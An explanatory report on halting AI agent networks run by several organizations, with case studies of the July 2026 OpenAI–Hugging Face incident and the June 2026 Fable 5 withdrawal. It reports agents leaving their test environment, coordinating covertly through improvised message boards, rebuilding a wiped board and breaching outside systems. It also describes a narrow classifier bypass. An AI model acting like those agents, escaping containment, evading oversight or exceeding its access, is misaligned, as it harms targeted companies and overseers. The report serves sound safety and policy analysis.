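# Coordinated shutdown of agent networks spanning multiple organizations

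## What it means to halt agents run by different organizations

An AI agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it use tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. It can search a catalogue, send an order, pay for it and start other agents to do parts of the work. An agent's operator is the organization that runs it and can stop it directly. An agent network is a group of agents, run by two or more operators, that exchange messages, tasks, data or payments. Coordinated shutdown is the problem of stopping such a network when no single operator controls all of it.

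Agent networks that span organizations are new. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. The retailer Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still respond for the suppliers. Adoption has been faster in payments, where Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorize an agent to complete purchases. A deal in which every party uses an agent would require only a small change from current practice.

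### One order, three companies

Suppose company A, a grocery chain, has an agent that buys stock. At 9:00 it orders 400 crates of yoghurt from company B, a dairy. It also gives B's agent a payment token, which is a type of credential (a digital key that lets an agent use an account or service). B's agent starts two sub-agents. One reserves the crates in the warehouse system and schedules the packing, and the other uses A's token to charge a deposit. B's agent then books a refrigerated truck through company C, a freight broker whose own agent assigns the carrier. At 10:00 someone at A notices that the order should have been for 40 crates and stops A's agent.

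That stops only A's agent. B's agent, its two sub-agents and C's agent keep running because they no longer depend on it. Some work is still in transit. B has sent the deposit charge but the bank has not responded, and a message about the pick-up time is in C's queue. Other commitments are already binding, since B has accepted the order and C has hired a driver. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an action commits another organization, the organization that took it cannot reverse it alone and has to rely on cooperation, contract or law, all of which work at human speed.

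A will also struggle to find out what has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The party in charge receives a confirmation of cancellation, revokes the original token and sees its own process exit. All three observations are correct, but a message that a remote queue accepted earlier can still turn a reservation into a completed transaction. Asking B and C separately would not rule this out, because B can truthfully report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and C can truthfully report an empty inbox just before the message arrives.

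Zhu and Wang therefore allow three verdicts on a stop (complete, incomplete or undetermined) and never count a timeout as success. They add a check at the last point where an action takes effect, such as the bank's system, to refuse any action that relies on the withdrawn permission. In their tests, cancellation alone let an already scheduled action through, but the check blocked it. The tests covered only 17 registered outcomes and used no real outside providers. The method also needs B's and C's help, because outsiders can't confirm that a system has stopped if they can't query or block it.

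Operators' current controls fall well short of coordinated shutdown. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the stop functions of common agent software. A2A, a protocol through which agents give one another tasks, lets an operator request cancellation one task at a time, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Stopping agents is not much more reliable inside a single company. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. In all four designs that can hold an action for human approval, a second, parallel action went ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to stop it. Even a successful stop may not last. In July 2026, newly started OpenAI agents rebuilt, within two days, a message board that the company had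 wiped.

A could ask B and C to stop everything, but B's packing sub-agent may also be serving other customers. Zhan and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a smart-home system where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty device schedule and the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Blocking the planner's output at that point still let through 13 wrong lamp commands, the same number as with no response. Blocking every device command stopped those 13 but also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated agent. The researchers' own system records what each agent has read and stops only what the faulty data has reached. It blocked all the wrong commands and let all ten correct ones through.

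It could do so because a central coordinator read every site's logs and controlled switches at each site. A, B and C have no such coordinator. In a larger test with 63 agents, the logs arrived too slowly, and only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of faulty actions after the alarm.

### Freezing and undoing

A halt is any ordered stop to agents' activity, regardless of what happens to their past actions. A halt message carries the order to operators or agents and specifies its issuer, scope and duration.

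If A, B and C all stop their agents at 10:05 and do nothing else, the result is a freeze, which stops new actions and leaves the present state as it is. The crates stay reserved and the truck stays booked. A rollback also undoes actions already taken, or cancels their effects with new actions. In this case, B would release the crates and refund the deposit, and C would cancel the truck, perhaps for a fee.

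*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a rollback to restore an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, the party undoing the action must be able to write the old state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A's order fails the second and third conditions almost as soon as A's agent sends it, so only compensation is left. A refund can make up for the deposit but, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it cannot reverse a disclosure. If the order revealed the highest price A would pay, B now knows it. The paper also warns that a purchase may already have gone through after a timeout, and A's deposit is in that position at 10:05.

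Restoring a system to its exact earlier state can also destroy changes that others have made. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, deleting a table that an agent had added to a database returned the database to its starting condition, but also erased a row that someone else had entered in the meantime. If B reset its warehouse records to 9:00, it would lose every order that other customers had placed during the hour. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) concludes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's part may require coordination with the others.

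An operator can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) bases its theory on this distinction. Restoring the memory without reversing the changes is dangerous. If A restarts its agent from a copy made at 8:55, the agent has no record of the yoghurt order and may place it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists such duplicate actions among the failures that follow a restart. Of the 435 works it covers, 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

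### When stopping does harm

A stopped system is in a safe state if it does no further harm, including harm caused by the stop itself. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, objects that such provisions seldom settle what counts as safe. Even an escalator's red button can injure riders, because it stops the escalator at once. In the example, a freeze that is safe for B's database may spoil a truckload of yoghurt if C's agent stops while the driver is waiting for a delivery address.

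Engineers of industrial machinery faced this problem long ago. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, explains them in plain terms. Each category has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|---|
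| 0 | Power goes off at once | A ends its agent's process and revokes its access |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | C's agent sends the truck to a cold store, confirms its arrival and shuts down |
| 2 | The machine stops and keeps its power | B's agent takes no new orders but keeps its access, so that it can answer C's questions |

A category 0 stop gives up control of whatever is still moving. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that a drive without power coasts to a standstill only if no outside force works against it; a motor that holds up a load may drop it. ISO 13850 still permits only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. It also requires a manual reset, which must permit the machine to restart without triggering the restart itself. A plausible reason for excluding category 2 is that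 a machine that still has power can move again if its controller is faulty. An agent that keeps its credentials poses the same risk.

A machine usually has one owner and one stop circuit, and its engineers choose the stop category beforehand. An agent, however, depends on a model, a running program, credentials and money, often from different companies, and A, B and C may each need a different category at the same moment. The order also matters, because if A cuts its agent off first, C's agent has nobody to ask where the truck should go instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind any off switch: people must identify the dangerous activity in time (A has identified it, but an hour late), trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

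### Who can halt what

Halt authority is the recognized right to order a halt that others must follow. Company A has this authority over its own agent. Whether anyone has it over all three companies depends on what binds them together. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings.

Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. If the organizations were departments of one firm, its management could halt all their agents. The typical failure is technical, with a parent agent stopping while its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. Remedies include recursive shutdown, in which the parent passes the stop signal to its sub-agents, and time limits after which orphaned agents shut themselves down. Firms can easily misjudge whether they are in this setting. For example, a company that built its service for human customers is no longer in it once a customer sends an agent to use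 the service.

Federated governance covers organizations that accept common rules, such as those of an online marketplace. Each participant still stops its own agents, but the marketplace can also suspend them or pause activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit (stock exchanges call this a circuit breaker). It can also impose a waiting period before deals become final. Reid and colleagues describe a case without a waiting period, in which a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

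Open environments have no common authority. Organization A can stop its own agent, refuse further messages and ask organizations B and C to stop theirs, but it cannot force them to do so. It may not know whom to ask, since many agents carry no identity that an outsider could verify.

The most important gap that Reid and colleagues report concerns open environments. They consider the components of a joint halt well understood. Financial markets have circuit breakers, registries can roll back bad entries, and emergency response teams already coordinate the handling of cyberattacks. But nothing yet joins these components across platforms. No standards body has convened the operators to connect them, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption caused by triggering a halt.

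Stop controls perform so badly within single frameworks that "well understood" is generous. Perez's evidence supports this. Two language models coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm for the study, and about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it, and less often the legal authority. Of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when to resume. Operators who did convene would have to develop some of the necessary controls and procedures before they could combine them.

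Halting agents run by A, B and C raises four questions that blockchains, stock exchanges, power grids and railways have also faced when stopping many parties at once. The first is how the halt reaches everyone, including sub-agents unknown to whoever orders it. The second is who may order it. The third is what happens to past and pending actions, such as whether the yoghurt order stands, lapses or is reversed. The fourth is how the halt can be abused or fail. A competitor might forge a halt message to close B's dairy for a day. An operator might confirm that it has stopped while its agents keep working. This is one form of Byzantine fault, a failure in which a participant may behave arbitrarily and even tell different lies to different parties. The halt also fails if nobody uses it. Perez recounts that at a transit station near Boston in February 2026, riders spent more than twenty minutes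 walking past a man caught in an escalator, and none of them pressed the marked button beside them.

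## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

During internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered other companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

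The incident shows how long a halt can take even when one company has undisputed authority over the agents. It cannot show how several operators agree on a halt, because all the attacking agents had the same operator. The dates of OpenAI's own halts come from its August 2026 technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but METR did not check these dates because its remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. All times are in UTC.

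### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given software flaw. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server that OpenAI hosted. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on this server. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

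On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required. The shutdown failed because of that decision, not because of a fault in detection or tracing. Stopping the run would have caused little disruption, since it was a test that no customer depended on.

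The first real stop came about because the agents used the package server so heavily that it went down late on July 4. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5 and found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some evaluations. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened.

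The rebuild closed the takeover route the responders had found, and it happened to erase the agents' messages. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the response leaders did not realize that agents had been coordinating through the server, so they treated the event as a server compromise.

Evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents that METR later studied began running at about 21:00 that day, and at 00:06 on July 8 agents reached the internet again. By 16:01 they had a new message board. OpenAI had closed only the security holes it knew about on the server, and the rebuild had not changed the model that drove most of this activity, so the agents had the same tendencies as before. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board and internet route were open, and later found that training had rewarded some of the unauthorized communication.

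### Hugging Face stops the intrusion alone

The agents ran their first known command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on July 11, a Saturday. Several of the company's security tools produced signals, but nobody combined them while the attack was running, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's July 27 report. Starting from one machine, the agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

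At around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously. All eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not mentioned a time when many of them would run out of budget together. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept working inside Hugging Face for another day and a half. They could continue because the stolen credentials and the tools were on the shared board, where any agent could get them.

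Hugging Face ended the intrusion on July 13 by revoking credentials and cutting network access. It also contacted the cloud company Modal, because the agents were launching part of the attack from a customer's application running there. The last recorded action came at 14:14, about 46 hours after the first command. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also closed the original way in and rebuilt the affected machines.

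Hugging Face could do all of this without knowing who ran the agents, which is a major advantage of a halt at the target. But the agents kept running. One found that its key no longer worked and considered telling the others. Another got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Between July 13 and July 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's research network and gained administrator access to part of it.

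### Two investigations, one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out but not which model was involved or who was operating it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the company had already gone to the police. Its investigators wanted to use AI models to help them go through more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on their own machines.

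On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three more days passed before either company realized that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert at 12:03 on July 19 about unusual account activity around the package server. Nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

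Some of the July 19 agents ran on a different internal model. They regained administrator access with key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage. Stopping the earlier agents on July 13 would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also removed that material and code. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used as message boards.

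Later that day, OpenAI realized that the two cases were the same. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this from a talk OpenAI gave.

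A matching credential is good evidence if it was never public, because then few people besides the attacker and the victim could have it. Exposure on the internet weakens that evidence, and 14 of the credentials the agents used had been exposed. OpenAI does not specify whether the two that matched were among them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside account in which the agents had stored the files, so three separate traces pointed to the same source. OpenAI went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

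### Ten days to finish stopping

The halt began with an order on July 19 to stop the test runs, and further shutdowns followed over the next ten days. By July 20 OpenAI had blocked all new launches of ExploitGym. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models, and OpenAI had locked away the model files. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

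| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of June 27 | Package server taken offline, July 5 | 8 days |
| Evaluations resumed, July 7 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs, July 19 | 12 days |
| First known command at Hugging Face, July 11, 16:07 | Last recorded action there, July 13, 14:14 | 46 hours |
| Last recorded action at Hugging Face, July 13, 14:14 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs, July 19, 17:37 | 6 days, 3 hours |
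| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Companies link their cases, July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert of July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
| OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs, July 19 | Last known checkpoint shut down, July 29 | 10 days |

The report of July 23 was wrong, since a checkpoint was still running six days later. The order of July 25 also casts doubt on it, because if every workload had stopped, there should have been little training or use left to stop, unless the first report covered only some kinds of work. Zhu and Wang's rule of treating a stop as undetermined until someone has checked every place where work could continue would have suited this case. OpenAI had full control of its own machines and still needed ten days to find every copy. An outside company that received OpenAI's confirmation on July 23 would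 have had no way to spot the mistake.

The halt also did not extend to public sales of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR attributes about 5 percent of the agents in the attack to that model. The agents in the tests had run without the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for coding agents cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than one percent of its earlier level. This result supports keeping the product available, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and designed the measure after the incident.

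### Would a shared halt channel have helped?

Even if AI companies had maintained a common channel for halt messages on July 13, Hugging Face could not have addressed a message to OpenAI, because it did not know that OpenAI was involved. Had it known, it could only have asked, since it had no legal power to order a stop. Otherwise, Hugging Face would have had to send every company a very broad request, such as to stop all agents capable of hacking. That would have interrupted legitimate security work at many companies based on one company's report. Hugging Face also suspected either a tampered commercial model or an unrestricted open one. If a criminal had been running an open model on private machines, they would have ignored the message, and no provider could have cut off the model.

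Asking operators to search their systems would have been more useful than asking them to stop. Hugging Face could have sent every operator the credentials it had already replaced, which were harmless by then, and asked them to look for copies. OpenAI's package server had held stolen Hugging Face credentials since the early hours of July 11, when agents posted them on the message board. A search on the evening of July 13 might have found them six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

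That would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. It would have helped OpenAI most, since the agents spent those six days breaking into OpenAI's own network. It would also have helped other companies that the agents might have entered next. To protect Hugging Face, the channel would have had to carry evidence during the attack, when Hugging Face had not yet connected its own alerts.

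Even a search might have failed. According to noze, an ordinary scan of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Victims also have reasons to keep such evidence to themselves. A company that believes it is dealing with a criminal may not want to reveal what it has found, and Hugging Face saw keeping attack data on its own systems as a benefit of running its own model. Even having a channel didn't ensure that evidence was compared. OpenAI and Hugging Face used an existing one on July 17 but did not compare theirs.

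Hugging Face had clues that could have led it directly to OpenAI. According to METR, it rejected some of the agents' requests on July 10 as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The agents then looked for ways around the block. The package server's address was another clue. It could equally have meant that an intruder had taken over a machine at OpenAI, but OpenAI was the right company to call in either case. In late May, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create storage on the site. If OpenAI had traced and reported that activity at the time, Hugging Face might have thought to contact OpenAI in July.

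The agents also used services that had no reason to suspect anything. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 28 that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and staging post and another to store data, and they only read from the remaining two. They also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, without breaking into them. Modal said that its own platform had remained secure and that its customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet.

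Each of these companies could see at most its own part of the attack. Hugging Face could identify Modal as one source of the activity and contact it, and Modal could close off the application, but neither step stopped an agent at OpenAI. Only the operator's logs could show everywhere the agents had been, and nine days passed between OpenAI's alert of July 19 and its public count of the four accounts. A halt channel would therefore need to carry messages both ways, so that victims could send evidence to identify the operator and the operator could then warn everyone else its agents had reached.

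### Stop signals among the agents

The agents had developed a crude halt protocol, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling one another's work on shared tools. It often worked. When one coordinator asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, agents that read the message reasoned that they should wait for permission. In other cases it was a formality. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. Another complained that a rival group had ignored its requests to pause.

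Forgery soon became a problem too. On July 13 an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent them. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages. The signatures proved only that the same agent had sent several messages, because nothing connected a key to anyone with real authority. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

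OpenAI's responders could not have relied on this protocol to halt the agents. A human who posted HOLD would have looked like another agent, and a false order to continue could be just as persuasive. One agent hesitated because it considered an action against Hugging Face unauthorized, then carried on when another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. If that succeeds, agents should also be less likely to obey forged stop orders, but a genuine halt message will need proof of its origin that an agent can check. Until halt messages carry such proof, operators have to stop agents by ending their processes and cutting off their access.

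### Who may now order a stop at OpenAI

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its plan also covers who can isolate systems and notify affected companies, and it names behaviour that should trigger a response, including unauthorized coordination between agents. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and page staff when they find something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

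Under the new rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The rule would have led to a pause that day if the monitors had ranked the alert among the most severe, because the staff had confirmed the activity behind the alert and so could not have called it false. On July 19 the rule would have cut the wait from 334 minutes to about 30, counting from when someone was paged.

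To shut down test runs faster, OpenAI is also building tools that find and halt them across the whole company by type of agent, workload or task, and a system that ends a run if nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Automatic stops are easy to justify for tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but they would be riskier for agents in the middle of customers' transactions, where the stop itself may do harm.

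According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from replaying a known incident, after the company had used what it learned from its investigation to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. A page also doesn't guarantee a halt, since the June 27 alert reached people too. OpenAI's willingness to delay its own training is more convincing evidence of a change. It paused parts of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

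Outsiders can judge little of this themselves. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate most of its reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The team could not rule out that the model had misled them. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

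The new rules also apply only to people inside OpenAI. The plan provides for telling other companies when agents have affected them, but it gives those companies no procedure for requesting a pause. If Hugging Face found suspicious agents in its systems again and guessed correctly whose they were, it would still have to find someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop them and persuade that person to act.

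## Halting at the model provider: the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, Hugging Face could shut unknown agents out of its systems, but it could not stop them. A model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it, can stop agents it knows nothing about. If it stops answering requests, every agent that relies on the model, whoever operates it, can no longer choose its next step. Anthropic did this on June 12, when it cut off two models for all customers because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals and it could not tell which users those were.

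### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Perez describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a program run with the government. In Fable, programs called classifiers passed any request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

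The government's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

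The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos first, in late June. A method of evading Fable's safeguards had prompted the order, so Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, and the government validated the fix. The controls ended on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

The directive was aimed at foreigners but stopped access for everyone, because a provider can only cut off a group of users it can identify. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Agents would make such controls harder to apply. If a foreign grocery chain's agent places an order with an American dairy's agent, the request to the model comes from the dairy,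 even though a foreign customer triggered it. The directive has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have covered that request.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. That is a serious concern because the classifiers separated the public product from the restricted one. A broad enough bypass would have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic and the government had reserved for vetted defenders. There is also a case for stopping early, since a provider can restore access later but cannot undo an attack. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with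 Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the bypass turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a general way around its safeguards. Anthropic argued that no provider can rule out narrow bypasses, so applying the same standard to every provider would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

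Anthropic's best argument is that attackers could get the same help from other models, in which case the order added little safety. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the public cannot check either side's evidence. An export control is hard to defend either way, because a bypass works just as well for an American. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied in full and left the bypass open to every US citizen with an account. The new classifier addressed the bypass itself, which suggests that there was something to fix and that a narrower order might have been enough.

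### Why one refusal stops so many agents

An agent's program sends the model a description of the task and the results so far. The model returns the next action, the program carries it out through a tool, and the cycle repeats. If the provider stops responding, each agent can complete only the actions it has already received. The provider can therefore halt agents without a list of their operators, including sub-agents that nobody else knows about, as long as they use the same model.

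Anthropic apologized to customers for the disruption, but its June 12 statement did not address agents in the middle of a task or give operators a procedure for winding them down. Judging from how agents work, their programs presumably kept running and received refusals. Each program would then have stopped with an error, tried again, alerted a person or called another model, depending on how its operator had written it. In the terms used for industrial machinery, the withdrawal was a category 0 stop for the agents' decision-making, but it did not stop anything else.

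Suppose the dairy's agent had been running on Fable 5 and lost access just after charging the deposit. The bank still processes the charge, but nobody schedules the packing. The freight broker's agent uses another provider's model, so the truck stays booked and the agent's questions about the pick-up go unanswered. The halt has stopped only one of the three companies, and the other two are waiting for the dairy.

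Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. None of them stops everything.

| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools | Operator | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Operator or cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
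| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with its tool requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold, since export controls govern purchase and not use |
| The electricity | Utility or data center | Effects outside the building, while the logs may be lost |

A provider's halt also affects only its own servers. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained numbers that make it work) can run it privately, as Hugging Face's investigators did with GLM-5.2. If another company hosts a copy of a model, that company may have to act too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers an emergency shutdown relatively straightforward for systems confined to data centers, so it includes measures to keep dangerous systems from spreading. Once copies exist, even a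 court or regulator may struggle to confirm that they are gone. Perez notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

### Fallbacks that undo the halt

Companies have good reason to prepare for another withdrawal like the one on June 12. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that government shutdown orders could disrupt businesses that depend on frontier models. An obvious precaution is to automatically send requests to a second provider whenever the first one fails. An agent set up this way could have kept working through the Fable withdrawal with barely a pause, perhaps without its operator noticing.

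Whether switching models defeats a halt depends on what was wrong. On June 12 the government was worried about one model's safeguards, so moving to another model was a reasonable response. But if the grocery chain's agent keeps sending a mistaken order, the fault is in its task or memory, and a new model will carry on from where the old one stopped. Similarly, inside OpenAI in July, agents running on a second model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

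Fallbacks also make it easier to order a halt. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to AI incidents, raised the concern that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more applications came to depend on it. A company has less reason to hesitate if a hospital using its model has a tested backup. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an interruption, without relying on AI.

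Much of the conflict comes from programs treating every refusal as an outage. If the refusal included a halt message with its issuer, scope and reason, an operator could allow automatic switching when servers fail or when one model is unsafe, and forbid it when the halt concerns the agent's task. The task would then go to a person, such as a dispatcher who phones the truck driver. Careful operators might adopt this rule, but careless or hostile ones would not. Stopping their agents would require every provider that might receive the diverted requests to refuse them as well.

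### Who may order a provider to stop

When the directive arrived, no US law on AI gave anyone the power to halt a running system. An executive order signed a week earlier recognized the risks of advanced AI and of agents but did not settle who could order a halt. The voluntary accord that the White House and six companies signed on September 29 does not cover halting either.

*The AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create such a power. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to take four measures:

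- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a specified risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance itself, by audit or inspection, rather than rely on the company's confirmation, which could be mistaken, as the one OpenAI's staff gave on July 23 was. Defying an order could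 cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Fable case, since a narrow bypass with no known harm is hard to fit into any of those categories. It might not have applied to the OpenAI breach in July either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing and that the breach began inside a test. The department could argue that the exception requires a controlled environment and that the agents had left theirs. But most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others.

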